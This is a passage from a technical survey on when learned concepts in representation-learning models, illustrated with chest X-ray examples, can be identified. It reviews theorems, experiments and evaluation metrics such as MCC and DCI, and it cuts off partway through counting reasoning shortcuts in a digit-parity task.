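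## Identifying concepts from many classes, related tasks or a few concept labels

iVAE and CLAP use a label only through its effect on the distribution of each concept, and for a general decoder they need about twice as many label values as concepts. A hospital often has other information. Some diseases affect the heart but not the lungs, a doctor can collect the X-rays that show an enlarged heart, the same images serve many diagnostic tasks, and an expert can measure the heart in a few of them. Each of these facts can help to determine the concepts.

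### Classes that affect different concepts

A child who sees pictures of sharks and turtles can pick out the shell as a feature because only the turtles have one. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, build a theory on comparisons of this kind. Their data are images with class labels. The model has to learn a binary matrix $M$ that records which class changes the distribution of which concept. The concepts must be independent given the class, but their densities can have any smooth form, and the decoder can be any smooth one-to-one function with a smooth inverse.

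The following table applies the pattern from the paper's own example to X-rays.

| | Disease 1 | Disease 2 | Disease 3 | Disease 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart shape | affected | – | – | affected |
| Lung shape | – | affected | affected | affected |
| Diaphragm height | affected | – | affected | – |

The main condition, structural diversity, requires that for every ordered pair of concepts, some class affects the first but not the second. Disease 1 affects the heart but not the lungs, disease 2 affects the lungs but not the heart, and the table contains a suitable disease for each of the other four ordered pairs.

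The proof compares two models that fit the data. Let $T$ be the matrix of derivatives of the learned concepts with respect to the true ones. If a change of disease moves a patient's true concepts by a small vector $d$, it moves the learned ones by $Td$.

1. For a given disease, $d$ has nonzero entries only for the concepts which that disease affects. Zheng and colleagues assume that $d$ varies enough across patients to span all combinations of these concepts.
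2. Combining such vectors isolates one affected concept $k$ at a time. Column $k$ of $T$ can therefore have nonzero entries only for learned concepts that the disease also affects.
3. Because $T$ is invertible, one can pair each true concept with a learned concept that depends on it. After reordering, the learned matrix must contain every entry of the true $M$.
4. The theorem allows the learned model no more nonzero effects than the true one, so the two matrices are equal up to the order of the concepts.

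The learned version of a concept $v$ can therefore depend on another concept $k$ only if every disease that affects $k$ also affects $v$. No two concepts in the table are related in this way, so each learned concept is an invertible function of one true concept.

The same rule can guarantee some concepts even when it cannot guarantee all of them. If the hospital has no images of disease 1, every remaining disease that affects the heart or the diaphragm also affects the lungs, so the learned lung variable may contain all three concepts. The heart and diaphragm variables are still correct, because diseases 2 and 3 affect the lungs but not the heart, and so on for the other pairs. The iVAE theorem, by contrast, gives no guarantee for any concept if there are too few label values.

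### How many classes this really takes

Structural diversity requires few classes. Five diseases form ten different pairs, so the condition holds if each of ten concepts responds to a different pair. The iVAE condition requires 21 classes for ten Gaussian concepts.

However, images from five classes cannot determine ten concepts under such general assumptions. In the section on CLAP, a flow moved patients to new concept values without changing two given densities. The construction extends to $n$ concepts and up to $n-1$ classes. The ratios between the class densities then impose at most $n-2$ constraints, so the points where all the ratios are constant form surfaces of at least two dimensions, and the flow can move patients within them. With ten concepts, a rival model with mixed concepts can therefore reproduce the images of up to nine classes. Its concepts have the same distributions within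 each class as the true ones, so it also has the same matrix $M$.

The theorem avoids this rival by limiting how one patient's concepts would change if only the disease were different. Step 4 applies to these individual changes, and the proof assumes that both models describe the same change in the same patient. X-rays of different patients do not provide this information. In their experiments, Zheng and colleagues penalize the entries of the learned $M$, but this would not penalize the rival.

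A further condition concerns style factors, which no class affects. The theorem requires every set of latent states that cannot be described by the style factors alone to have different probabilities in at least two classes. Zheng and colleagues consider this very likely in practice, but it cannot hold if any style factor is continuous. For example, let $s$ be brightness, with median zero, and consider the patients with either $h > 0$ and $s > 0$, or $h \le 0$ and $s < 0$. Since brightness is independent of heart shape and disease, this set has probability one half in every class. The theorem therefore does not establish that the style factors separate from the concepts, and the earlier example of rotated brightness and contrast shows that they may not.

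In experiments with 10,000 synthetic samples, Zheng and colleagues compared data that satisfied structural diversity with data generated without that constraint. Over ten runs, the MCC was higher and varied less when the condition held. But they drew the class-dependent concepts from only two Gaussian distributions, too few for identifiability with a general decoder. Their software uses a type of invertible network designed to preserve volume. Yang and colleagues need only two classes under that restriction, which may explain part of the success. Zheng and colleagues also chose the strength of the penalty using the MCC, which can be calculated only when the true concepts are known.

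On images of clothing, the learned variables with the largest variation appeared to control sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width. On 70,000 photographs of faces, the concepts were less cleanly separated. The variable for age changed skin, eyes and face shape together, and the one for makeup changed lipstick, eye shadow and powder. Zheng and colleagues interpret these mixtures as cases where only the partial guarantee applies. That is plausible, but poor training would produce the same mixtures. They also report a mutual information gap of 8.135 as a sign of strong disentanglement. The usual version of this score cannot exceed 1, so the figure is presumably a percentage, and 8% would be low.

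### Image collections filtered by concept

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, in *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (2024), instead require an unfiltered dataset and several smaller ones selected by concept. A doctor could make the smaller collections from an image archive by keeping, for each one, the images that show a chosen concept at roughly a chosen level. The theory does not require a record of which concepts the doctor used for which collection.

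They define a concept as a linear projection of the latent space. With $x = f(z)$, where $f$ is differentiable and one-to-one, a one-dimensional concept is a vector $a$, and its value for an image is $\langle a, z\rangle$. Human judgment is noisy, so the doctor keeps images near the target value $b$ rather than exactly at it. The filtered collection has the density

$$p_C(z) \;\propto\; p(z)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\langle a, z\rangle - b)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

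A filter on several concepts multiplies several such factors. The whole archive can have any density $p(z)$, so heart and lung shape can be strongly correlated, which iVAE does not allow within groups.

To see how filtering reveals a concept, compare how common an image is in a filtered collection and in the whole archive. The unknown density $p(z)$ cancels, as does the decoder's effect on volume, so only the filter remains. Suppose $\sigma = 1$ and the hospital has three collections:

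| Filter | Negative log of the relative frequency, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Heart near 1 | $g_1 = (h-1)^2/2$ |
| Lung near 1 | $g_2 = (l-1)^2/2$ |
| Heart near 2 and lung near −1 | $g_3 = (h-2)^2/2 + (l+1)^2/2$ |

For the patient with $h = 1.4$ and $l = -0.3$, $g_1$ is 0.08, so the heart value is 0.4 away from 1, at either 1.4 or 0.6. Likewise, $g_2$ narrows the lung value to −0.3 or 2.3. The squares cancel in $g_1 + g_2 - g_3$, which leaves $h - 2l$ plus a constant. For this patient $h - 2l$ is 2.0, and only the correct pair among the four candidates gives that value. If the third filter had also used the values 1 and 1, $g_3$ would equal $g_1 + g_2$ and add no information.

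This calculation assumes that the target values and the filter's width are known. Without them, the theorem guarantees recovery of the concepts except for their order and each concept's unit, sign and zero point, which remain undetermined.

The theorem requires that, for any two concepts, some collection filters on the first but not the second. This is structural diversity with collections in place of classes. If every dark X-ray in the data also showed an enlarged heart, nobody could tell the two concepts apart. The collections must also differ enough in their combinations and target values that some weighted sum cancels all the squares but keeps a linear term for every concept, as $g_1 + g_2 - g_3$ does. For $n$ concepts and $n+1$ filtered collections, this is almost certain if any $n$ of the combinations are linearly independent and the target values are random. The total is $n+2$ datasets,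 including the unfiltered archive.

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) give the general proof in another version of the paper, *Learning Interpretable Concepts*. The proof uses the functions $g$, which the data determine for every image.

1. Find the images for which the sum of $g$ over some of the collections is smallest. They form a surface whose dimension falls by one for each concept that appears in at least one of those filters. In the example, the minimum of $g_1$ fixes the heart, while the minimum of $g_3$ fixes both heart and lung. Repeating this for every group of collections reveals which filter used which concepts.
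2. Hold all concepts but one fixed in the same way, and compare the minima for different collections. This gives the distances between the target values of the remaining concept.
3. Any two models that fit the data now have the same functions $g$ of their concepts, once they share a common order, unit, sign and zero point. Differentiating these functions, and using the weighted sum that cancels the squares, shows that the concept values themselves agree.

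The iVAE argument also works here, but it needs $2n + 1$ datasets because it treats each concept and its square as separate quantities. It allows the filter's width to differ between datasets, whereas the argument that needs fewer datasets requires the width to stay the same for each concept. A doctor who is stricter on some days than on others would violate that requirement.

Requiring concepts to be linear is less restrictive than it sounds, because $f$ is unrestricted and one can often choose latent coordinates in which a curved concept becomes straight. The Gaussian filter is the stronger assumption because it determines the scale on which a concept is recovered. If the doctor's judgment had constant Gaussian error in the cube of the heart measurement, the method would recover the cube rather than the measurement itself.

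### What filtering gives up

Causal representation learning aims to recover all the latent factors that generated the data and the causal relations between them. Its theorems commonly need at least one dataset for each latent factor, often from an experiment that changes that factor. For a process with 1,000 latent factors and five concepts of interest, Rajendran and colleagues compare the roughly 1,000 datasets this would require with the seven filtered or unfiltered datasets their approach needs. Filtering is also possible where experiments are not. For example, a hospital cannot change patients' heart shapes, but it can filter patient data by heart shape.

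However, the method recovers only the concepts used in the filters. All other latent factors, including style, remain undetermined, as does the decoder's dependence on them. The theorem also gives no causal graph. A doctor could read heart and lung shape from a new image but could not conclude that treating the heart would change the lungs. Rajendran and colleagues point out that if the concepts are causal variables, one can still apply ordinary causal inference methods to the recovered values, though inferring causes from observational data is itself difficult.

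Whether this is a loss depends on the purpose. The true generating factors of an image may not match anything people have words for, and people keep inventing concepts, such as "mobile phone", that no fixed list of factors would contain. For a predictor that explains its diagnoses, a few concepts chosen by doctors may be more useful than a complete list.

### Tests of filtered concepts

In simulations, Rajendran and colleagues trained a network to distinguish each filtered collection from the unfiltered data. Its last layer computes a weighted sum of the learned concepts and their squares, the same form as the functions $g$. They used $n + 1$ filtered collections in every simulation and averaged the results over five runs.

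| Concepts | Latents | Measurements | Decoder | $R^2$ | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | Linear | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | Nonlinear | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | Linear | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | Nonlinear | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | Linear | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | Nonlinear | 0.94 | 0.87 |

$R^2$ remains at 0.94 or above, but the MCC falls below 0.9 in three of the four settings with more than two concepts. The networks thus recovered the space spanned by the concepts more reliably than the individual concepts. Since the theorem guarantees recovery of the individual concepts, the difference probably comes from finite data or imperfect training. The largest test in this table had four concepts, far fewer than a medical application might need.

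Rajendran and colleagues also examined two versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. A caption works somewhat like a filter, since images captioned "a red flower" are selected for two concepts. Using images of simple objects with known properties, the researchers fitted a direction for each property. Values along the shape direction clustered at different levels for cubes, cylinders, balls and ellipsoids, and the values from the two models were approximately linearly related. The researchers needed labels to find these directions, and they stress that CLIP's training objective does not match their theory.

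In another test, they changed the internal activations of LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to make its answers more truthful. Accuracy on the multiple-choice part of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, rose from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for the best existing variant they tested. However, the model's other outputs also changed more. They assumed that the model already represents truthfulness linearly, so the experiment tests a use of the theory rather than the recovery of concepts.

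### Many tasks that each use few concepts

A radiology department may use the same X-rays to predict heart failure, lung infection and the length of a hospital stay. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues show in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2023) that such a set of tasks can determine the concepts if each task depends on only a few of them. All tasks share one concept extractor, and each has its own linear predictor. Training selects concepts that allow accurate predictions with as few nonzero weights as possible.

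The argument has two stages. If the tasks are varied enough, any two extractors that give the same predictions are related by an invertible linear map, because the predictions amount to enough linear equations to solve for the concepts. Sparsity then has to rule out the remaining mixtures. Consider three tasks whose correct scores are $h$, $l$ and $2h + l$, and the mixed concepts $u = h + l$ and $v = h - l$ from the beginning of the report:

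| Task | Using $h$ and $l$ | Using $u$ and $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $h$ | $0.5u + 0.5v$ |
| 2 | $l$ | $0.5u - 0.5v$ |
| 3 | $2h + l$ | $1.5u + 0.5v$ |
| Nonzero weights | 4 | 6 |

In a predictor for the third task alone, the two sets of concepts give the same accuracy and need the same number of weights. Across all three tasks, the true concepts need fewer weights.

Sparsity can also favour the wrong concepts. If the only two tasks had the scores $h + l$ and $h - l$, the mixed concepts $h + l$ and $h - l$ would need two nonzero weights, while the true concepts $h$ and $l$ would need four. The theorem therefore requires the weights to vary among tasks that use the same concepts, so that no fixed mixture suits them all. It also requires that, for each concept, every other concept is used by at least one task that does not use the first. This is the same condition as for the table of diseases,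 with tasks in place of classes.

The method recovers the concepts up to permutation and scaling without a decoder or a model of how they are distributed, so the concepts can be correlated. The main risk is that real tasks may not be sparse in the concepts a doctor would choose. The length of a hospital stay, for example, probably depends on nearly all of them, and such a task does little to separate them. The method also cannot recover a concept that no task uses, because that concept has no effect on the predictions.

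Counting nonzero weights exactly is impractical, so Lachapelle and colleagues use a two-level procedure. The inner level fits a predictor for each task with a penalty that favours sparse weights, and the outer level adjusts the shared extractor. They also tested a version on few-shot classification, in which a model learns new classes from a handful of images. This version was about as accurate as other methods, although each task used only a fraction of the learned features. This shows that sparse predictors can work well on real images, but not that their features are the right concepts.

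### Adding a few concept labels

The doctor cannot tell from any of these methods which learned variable is heart shape. In *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025), Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane first apply a method from causal representation learning to data without concept labels, which gives latent variables in an unknown order and on unknown scales. They then use a small number of images with expert concept labels to match these variables to named concepts.

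The approach separates learning the latent variables from matching them to concepts. A concept bottleneck model does both at once, so it has to learn from the labels how an image shows heart shape, which can take thousands of annotations. If the latent variables are already correct, the labels are needed only to find the right variable and its scale. Three labeled images are enough if there is no noise and the relation between variable and concept is linear. A straight line can pass through any two points, but with continuous data a wrong variable will almost never fit the third point too.

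With noise, the number of labels depends on how many candidates there are. Fokkema and colleagues prove a bound on the number of labels for linear relations that holds with high probability. A simpler calculation shows why such a number can be small. Suppose there are $d$ independent Gaussian variables, one for each of $d$ concepts, and $N$ images with labels for all the concepts. The probability that any wrong pair has a sample correlation above $t$ in absolute value is at most

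$$d(d-1)\,(1 - t^2)^{(N-2)/2}.$$

For $t = 0.7$, 25 labeled images bring this below 5% with ten concepts, and 39 images are enough with 100 concepts. If every correct pair has a sample correlation above 0.7, the matching then has no errors. The number of labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts, because each additional image makes every accidental match less likely.

Correlated concepts are harder to match to variables. If heart and lung shape have a correlation of 0.8, the lung variable will also pass the threshold for the heart label. A regression on all the variables at once can resolve this, because the lung variable adds nothing to the prediction once the heart variable is included. However, the regression needs more labels as the correlation rises. Adding a group lasso, a penalty that removes whole groups of terms, also allows each concept to be a nonlinear function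 of its variable. Fokkema and colleagues draw on the theory of this method.

The guarantee for the labels depends on the variables learned beforehand. If these are $h + l$ and $h - l$, no one-to-one matching will produce a correct heart variable, however many labels the expert provides. But the expert can detect the problem from the labels, because even the best match will fit them poorly, whereas an expert who names variables by traversals may overlook a weak mixture.

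### Requirements and results compared

| Information used | What the data must include | Main assumptions | What the theory returns | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison across classes | Images with class labels | Concepts independent given the class; for any two concepts, a class that affects only the first of them; sparse changes in individual cases | Class-dependent concepts up to order and an invertible change of each, or only some of them if the classes are too similar | Names; concepts that always change together; style factors |
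| Filtering by concept | About $n+1$ filtered collections and one unfiltered archive for $n$ concepts | Linear concepts; Gaussian filters of constant width; varied combinations and target values | The $n$ concepts up to order, unit, sign and zero point | Names; all other latent factors; causal relations |
| Sparse use across tasks | Images with labels for many tasks | Linear predictors that use few concepts; varied weights and combinations | Concepts up to order, unit and sign | Names; concepts that no task uses |
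| A few concept labels | The data needed to learn the latent variables, plus a small set of images with concept labels | Latent variables already separated; a simple relation between each variable and its concept | Named concepts on the expert's scale | Any mixing left in the latent variables |

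## What remains of the guarantees in finite training

The identifiability theorems apply to a model that has the right form and matches the data distribution exactly. A hospital that trains a model on X-rays has a limited number of images, its optimizer stops near a good solution, and its decoder only approximates how X-rays arise. A VAE also maximizes the ELBO rather than the likelihood, and this can change which concepts it learns even with unlimited data.

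### A gap that depends on the decoder

The usual encoder treats the latents as independent. If they are correlated in the true posterior, the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood, which is a KL divergence, stays above zero however long training lasts. Two decoders can fit the images equally well but have different gaps, and training then favours the one with the smaller gap.

*Embrace the Gap* (Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) calculates the gap for a decoder with very little noise. It assumes as many measurements as latents, a smooth invertible decoder $f$, and Gaussian noise of variance $1/\gamma^2$ on each measurement, where $\gamma$ is large. In outline, the derivation has three steps.

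1. Let $z_0 = f^{-1}(x)$, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $f$ at $z_0$. Only latent states close to $z_0$ can explain the image $x$, and for these $f(z) \approx x + J(z - z_0)$. The prior hardly varies over such a small region. The posterior is therefore roughly a Gaussian centred at $z_0$, with inverse covariance $\Lambda = \gamma^2 J^\top J$.
2. Among Gaussians with independent components, the closest to this posterior has mean $z_0$ and variances $1/\Lambda_{kk} = 1/(\gamma^2\|J_k\|^2)$. The column $J_k$ describes how the image changes when concept $k$ changes by one unit.
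3. The KL divergence between the two Gaussians is then

$$\frac12\Big(\sum_k \log \Lambda_{kk} - \log\det\Lambda\Big) = \sum_k \log\|J_k\| - \log|\det J|.$$

The noise level cancels, so the gap does not disappear as the noise shrinks. The gap is zero if the columns of $J$ are perpendicular and positive otherwise. Reizinger and colleagues prove that, with the best encoder and a suitable prior such as a Gaussian, the ELBO equals the log-likelihood minus this gap, up to an error of order $1/\gamma^2$.

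The measurements $x_1 = 2h + l$ and $x_2 = h + l$ from the rotated Gaussians example show the effect. The three models below generate the same data distribution.

| Latent variables | Columns of $J$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| $h$ and $l$ (true) | $(2,\ 1)$ and $(1,\ 1)$ | 1.15 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | $(0.71,\ 0)$ and $(2.12,\ 1.41)$ | 0.59 |
| $0.85h + 0.53l$ and $0.85l - 0.53h$ | $(2.23,\ 1.38)$ and $(-0.20,\ 0.32)$ | 0 |

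Training a VAE on these measurements would favor the third model, in which both variables mix heart and lung. If the measurements were $x_1 = 2h$ and $x_2 = l$, the true columns would be perpendicular, and the ELBO would correctly rule out rotations that the likelihood cannot. The ELBO helps in this way only if the true concepts change the image in perpendicular directions. Two concepts that affect different pixels always do, but heart shape and image brightness may not, because they affect some of the same pixels.

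In experiments with three latents and a decoder with perpendicular columns, recovery improved as noise fell and worsened when an added linear map made the columns less perpendicular. The researchers also trained an ordinary VAE on images of simple shapes that varied in position, size and colour. In the best run, the correlations between true and learned factors ranged from 0.93 to 0.996. This test was favourable because the researchers left out rotation and shape, which they expected to cause problems.

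This preference may explain why some of the models that Locatello and colleagues trained without labels separated the true factors. However, Reizinger and colleagues presume that the datasets in that study did not meet the condition, which would fit how strongly the random seed affected its results.

### Posterior collapse

A VAE can also learn a latent variable that carries no information about the image. In posterior collapse, the posterior $p(z \mid x)$ equals the prior $p(z)$, so a variable labeled "heart shape" would have the same distribution for every patient. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (Wang, Blei and Cunningham, 2023) shows that the model itself can cause this collapse, which researchers have often blamed on the encoder or the optimizer.

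They call a latent variable non-identifiable, for given data and parameter values, if $p(x \mid z)$ is the same for every $z$. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(z \mid x) \propto p(z)\,p(x \mid z),$$

so the posterior equals the prior exactly when $p(x \mid z)$ does not depend on $z$. This is a much weaker notion of identifiability than the one used so far. The mixed variables $h + l$ and $h - l$ do not collapse, because different values produce different images.

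Collapse can occur at the maximum of the likelihood. Wang and colleagues consider data from two well-separated clusters and a VAE with two clusters and a fully flexible decoder. One maximum-likelihood solution assigns a learned cluster to each true cluster. In another, both learned clusters have the same distribution, and the decoder alone produces the separation in the data. This solution fits equally well, but it gives every data point a probability of one half for each learned cluster. If the true clusters were healthy and diseased patients, these probabilities would not help identify which group a patient belongs to.

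Noise can cause near-collapse in a different way. Suppose a latent has variance 1 and the only measurement of it has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Its posterior variance is $\sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$, which is 0.01 for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.9 for $\sigma = 3$. In the second case, the measurement hardly changes one's guess about the latent. Wang and colleagues observed the same pattern in a linear model with two latents, using sampling instead of an encoder.

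A decoder that gives a different image distribution for each latent state prevents exact collapse. Replacing ordinary decoders with such decoders, built from gradients of convex functions, raised the share of active latents from 10% to 100% on images of clothing and from 0% to 70% on restaurant and business reviews. A latent counted as active if the encoder's mean varied enough across the data. The theorem ruling out exact collapse covers only the exact posterior, which supports the earlier explanation of why some iVAEs do not use the image despite their guarantee.

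### Models that fit almost equally well

Training never reaches the exact optimum, and a finite dataset could not confirm it anyway. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, ask whether two models with nearly the same output distribution must have similar representations. They study networks that compute a vector $f(x)$ for the input and a vector $g(y)$ for each label, with

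$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big).$$

This class includes ordinary classifiers and many language models. If the vectors span the representation space and two models give exactly the same probabilities, their representations differ only by an invertible linear map.

The guarantee fails for probabilities that are only nearly the same. Suppose two classifiers give these probabilities for one X-ray:

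| | Pneumonia | Infiltration | Fracture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9990 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
| Model B | 0.9990 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |

The KL divergence is only 0.0018, because it weights each difference by a tiny probability. But model A places the image nearer to infiltration than to fracture, and model B does the opposite. Nielsen and colleagues base a proof on this idea. They keep the image vectors of two models fixed, arrange the label clusters in different orders, and lengthen the label vectors so that both models become more confident. In their simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while linear similarity, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed at about 0.001.

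If one of these models had generated the data, its log-likelihood would exceed the other's by only 0.0001 per example on average. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in its favour would take about 30,000 examples, even though the two representations have almost nothing in common.

Another proposed distance divides log-probabilities by their spread before comparing them, so that differences among unlikely labels count too. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$ and the representations have $M$ dimensions, then their dissimilarity is at most $2M\epsilon$ under the conditions assumed. A dissimilarity of 1 means no similarity, so with ten dimensions the bound is informative only for $\epsilon$ below 0.05.

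Two image classifiers trained from different random starts had similar losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other placed them between cars and horses. The KL divergence between the two was about 1.1, too large for the bound to apply. The pair therefore shows that similar accuracy is not enough to make representations similar, but it is not evidence about small KL divergences. On simple synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

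### Decoders that are slightly wrong

A small error in the assumed form of the decoder can also undo a guarantee. In *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) show this for the piecewise-affine decoders assumed in Kivva and colleagues' theorem. They generated data from two Gaussian latents with a piecewise-affine approximation of the radius-dependent rotation. The theorem identifies these latents up to a linear map. They then started a VAE at the correct decoder and encoder, but training moved it to a plain rotation of the data. The data distribution was so close to a standard Gaussian that the VAE's bias toward simple maps outweighed the evidence for the true decoder.

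The positive result concerns decoders that are close to local isometries. A local isometry is a conformal decoder that also preserves small distances. The deviation $\Theta$ measures how far the derivatives of the decoder and its inverse are from rotations, averaged over the latent space.

1. Among all models that generate the observed distribution, choose the one closest to a local isometry. A theorem from the study of elastic materials shows that a map whose derivative is close to some rotation at every point is close to a single rotation overall. The chosen latents are therefore a rotation of the true ones plus a small error.
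2. Linear independent component analysis can undo the rotation approximately if the true latents are independent and suitably non-Gaussian.

For small enough $\Theta$, this gives

$$\mathrm{MCC} \ge 1 - C\,\Theta^2.$$

Halving the deviation reduces the possible shortfall to a quarter. But the constant $C$ is unknown in practice, and the search in the first step is hard. The theorem also requires latents with bounded, connected support and does not cover finite samples. For X-rays, assuming a near-isometry is doubtful for the same reason as assuming a conformal decoder. A later paper, *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026), treats approximate recovery of groups of latents but leaves single latents to future work.

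### Agreement between training runs

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two claims that earlier work often combined. A representation is statistically identifiable if every optimal training run gives the same result, up to a stated class of changes. It is structurally identifiable if that result also matches the variables that generated the data. Both definitions allow an error $\epsilon$.

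Their first theorem covers networks whose final output is the same in every optimal run, such as autoencoders that learn the best possible reconstruction. If the part of the network after the representation stretches or shrinks small distances by at most a factor $1 + L$, the representations of two runs agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error proportional to

$$\sqrt{2L + L^2}.$$

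This factor rises from 0.14 at 1% distortion to 0.46 at 10%, so the guarantee weakens quickly. Linear independent component analysis can then align the individual variables, again with some error. Nelson and colleagues have to assume perfect reconstruction, independent non-Gaussian factors and a true decoder that also distorts distances only slightly to conclude that the variables are also the true ones.

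They tested the first claim on pairs of networks with the same design and training data. When they aligned two image classifiers only by reordering variables and flipping signs, the average mismatch was 0.38 of the width of the representation space. The best rotation, fitted to paired outputs from the two networks, reduced it to 0.21. Independent component analysis, which did not use the paired outputs, reached 0.31. As in Kivva and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, the representation spaces matched better as a whole than variable by variable.

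All runs can also converge to the same wrong concepts. In the example with $x_1 = 2h + l$ and $x_2 = h + l$, the model with zero gap is unique up to order and sign, so every successful VAE run would learn $0.85h + 0.53l$ and $0.85l - 0.53h$. The MCC would be 1 between runs but 0.85 with the true concepts. If two runs differ by more than order and scale, however, at least one of them has not recovered the true concepts.

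### When a high MCC hides mixed concepts

Even a researcher who knows the true concepts can misjudge their recovery. Suppose heart and lung shape both have variance 1, and the learned variables are

$$u = h + 0.5\,l, \qquad v = 0.5\,h + l.$$

If only the lungs change, the variable labeled "heart shape" changes half as much as it would for an equal change in the heart. When $h$ and $l$ have correlation $\rho$, the correlation between $h$ and $u$ is

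$$\frac{1 + 0.5\rho}{\sqrt{1.25 + \rho}},$$

and by symmetry this is also the MCC.

| Score | Independent concepts | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| MCC | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| $R^2$ for predicting the concepts from $u$ and $v$ | 1 | 1 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The mixing is the same in both columns, but the MCC rises to 0.98 because the lungs now carry much of the same information as the heart. Joshi and colleagues prove that the MCC of a mixed representation approaches 1 as the correlation between the concepts approaches 1. A test set in which heart and lung vary independently would remove this effect.

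The last row uses DCI, which scores disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. To compute the scores, one trains a predictor of each true concept from the learned variables and records how important each variable is to the prediction. Disentanglement is 1 if every learned variable matters for only one concept, completeness is 1 if every concept depends on only one learned variable, and informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are. In the example, $h = 1.33u - 0.67v$ and $l = 1.33v - 0.67u$. If importance is the size of the weight, two thirds of $u$'s importance is for heart and one third is for lung. The entropy of these shares is 0.92 bits, so disentanglement is 1 − 0.92 = 0.08.

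DCI thus detects mixing that the MCC and $R^2$ miss, but a value near zero does not distinguish moderate from complete mixing. The score also depends on the predictor and on the number of learned variables. In tests by Joshi and colleagues, the disentanglement score of a linearly mixed representation rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 variables per concept to about 0.80 with ten.

Missing concepts and small samples can also inflate the MCC. If a program averages only over matched pairs, a model that recovers one of ten concepts can have an MCC of 1. In small samples, chance correlations raise the score. Joshi and colleagues estimate an MCC of roughly $\sqrt{2\log m / n}$ for $m$ random variables and $n$ samples. For ten variables, that is about 0.48 with 20 images but only 0.07 with 1,000. They recommend reporting the score of a random representation alongside the model's.

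### Checks without the true concepts

On real X-rays, a hospital can check for collapse by seeing whether each learned variable changes across patients. It can also estimate the gap between the ELBO and the likelihood by comparing the ELBO with a tighter estimate that averages over several draws from the encoder. If two models have similar likelihoods but different ELBOs, the difference in ELBO comes from the encoder rather than from how well the models fit the images.

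If the hospital retrains the model from different random starts, a high $R^2$ with a low MCC between runs means that the learned space is stable but the individual variables are not. The hospital can also test the assumptions of its chosen theorem. For CLAP, the learned core factors should be independent within each disease group, and the ratios of their variances between groups should differ. Failing either test is evidence against the model, but the rival model in the section on CLAP would pass both despite having learned the wrong concepts.

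Another check is whether the variables remain useful when recording conditions change. Nelson and colleagues applied independent component analysis to the representation of a large network trained on microscope images of cells. They then trained classifiers to detect whether an experiment had altered a given gene, and tested them on unseen laboratory plates. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks an altered sample above an unaltered one.

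| Gene | Original variables | Uncorrelated, equal variance | The same, randomly rotated | Independent components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.725 | 0.749 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.679 | 0.705 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.792 | 0.815 |

Independent components gave the best result for all six genes in the study. The classifiers used decision trees, which split on one variable at a time, so their performance depends on the choice of axes. The gain over a random rotation therefore suggests that the components separate biological from technical variation better than arbitrary axes. The improvements were small, and a component could help on new plates while still combining several biological processes.

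## How a predictor can be right with the wrong concepts

Many concept-based predictors have no decoder and use discrete concepts, such as whether the heart is enlarged. If they learn from task labels alone, their concepts only have to produce the right answers. Because the concepts take finitely many values, we can list every solution that fits the labels and count those with the wrong concepts.

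The standard example uses MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The input is a pair of images, and the label records whether the sum of the two digits is odd. The intended concepts are the digits themselves, so images of a 7 and a 4 should give (7, 4), whose sum, 11, is odd. Suppose the extractor instead replaces every even digit with 0 and every odd digit with 1. The same images then give (1, 0), whose sum is also odd. The predicted label is correct for every pair, because whether a sum is odd depends only on whether each digit is odd. But the model can't tell a 3 from a 7, and adding its concepts for a 7 and a 4 gives 1 instead of 11.

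### Shortcuts under a fixed rule

In this example the rule that leads from concepts to label was correct. In neuro-symbolic models, which combine a neural network with logical rules, the designer often writes the rule and training adjusts only the extractor. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analysed solutions that reach the correct label through the wrong concepts, known as reasoning shortcuts, as unintended optima of the training objective. A better optimizer or more data of the same kind therefore does not prevent them. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) likewise treats them as an identifiability problem, since the labels are compatible with concept meanings that the designer did not foresee.

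Some shortcuts are even simpler than the parity example. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes models that satisfy a constraint of the form "if P, then Q" by never predicting P. A model trained on the rule "if there is pneumonia, there is a shadow on the lung" could satisfy it by never reporting pneumonia, without learning to detect shadows.

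We can count the shortcuts by hand in a small version of the parity task where the digits are 0, 1 and 2, the training data contain all pairs, and one extractor processes each image separately. To keep all labels correct, the extractor must either preserve the parity of all the digits or reverse the parity of all of them.

- If it preserves parity, 0 and 2 can each become 0 or 2, and 1 has to stay 1. This gives four extractors.
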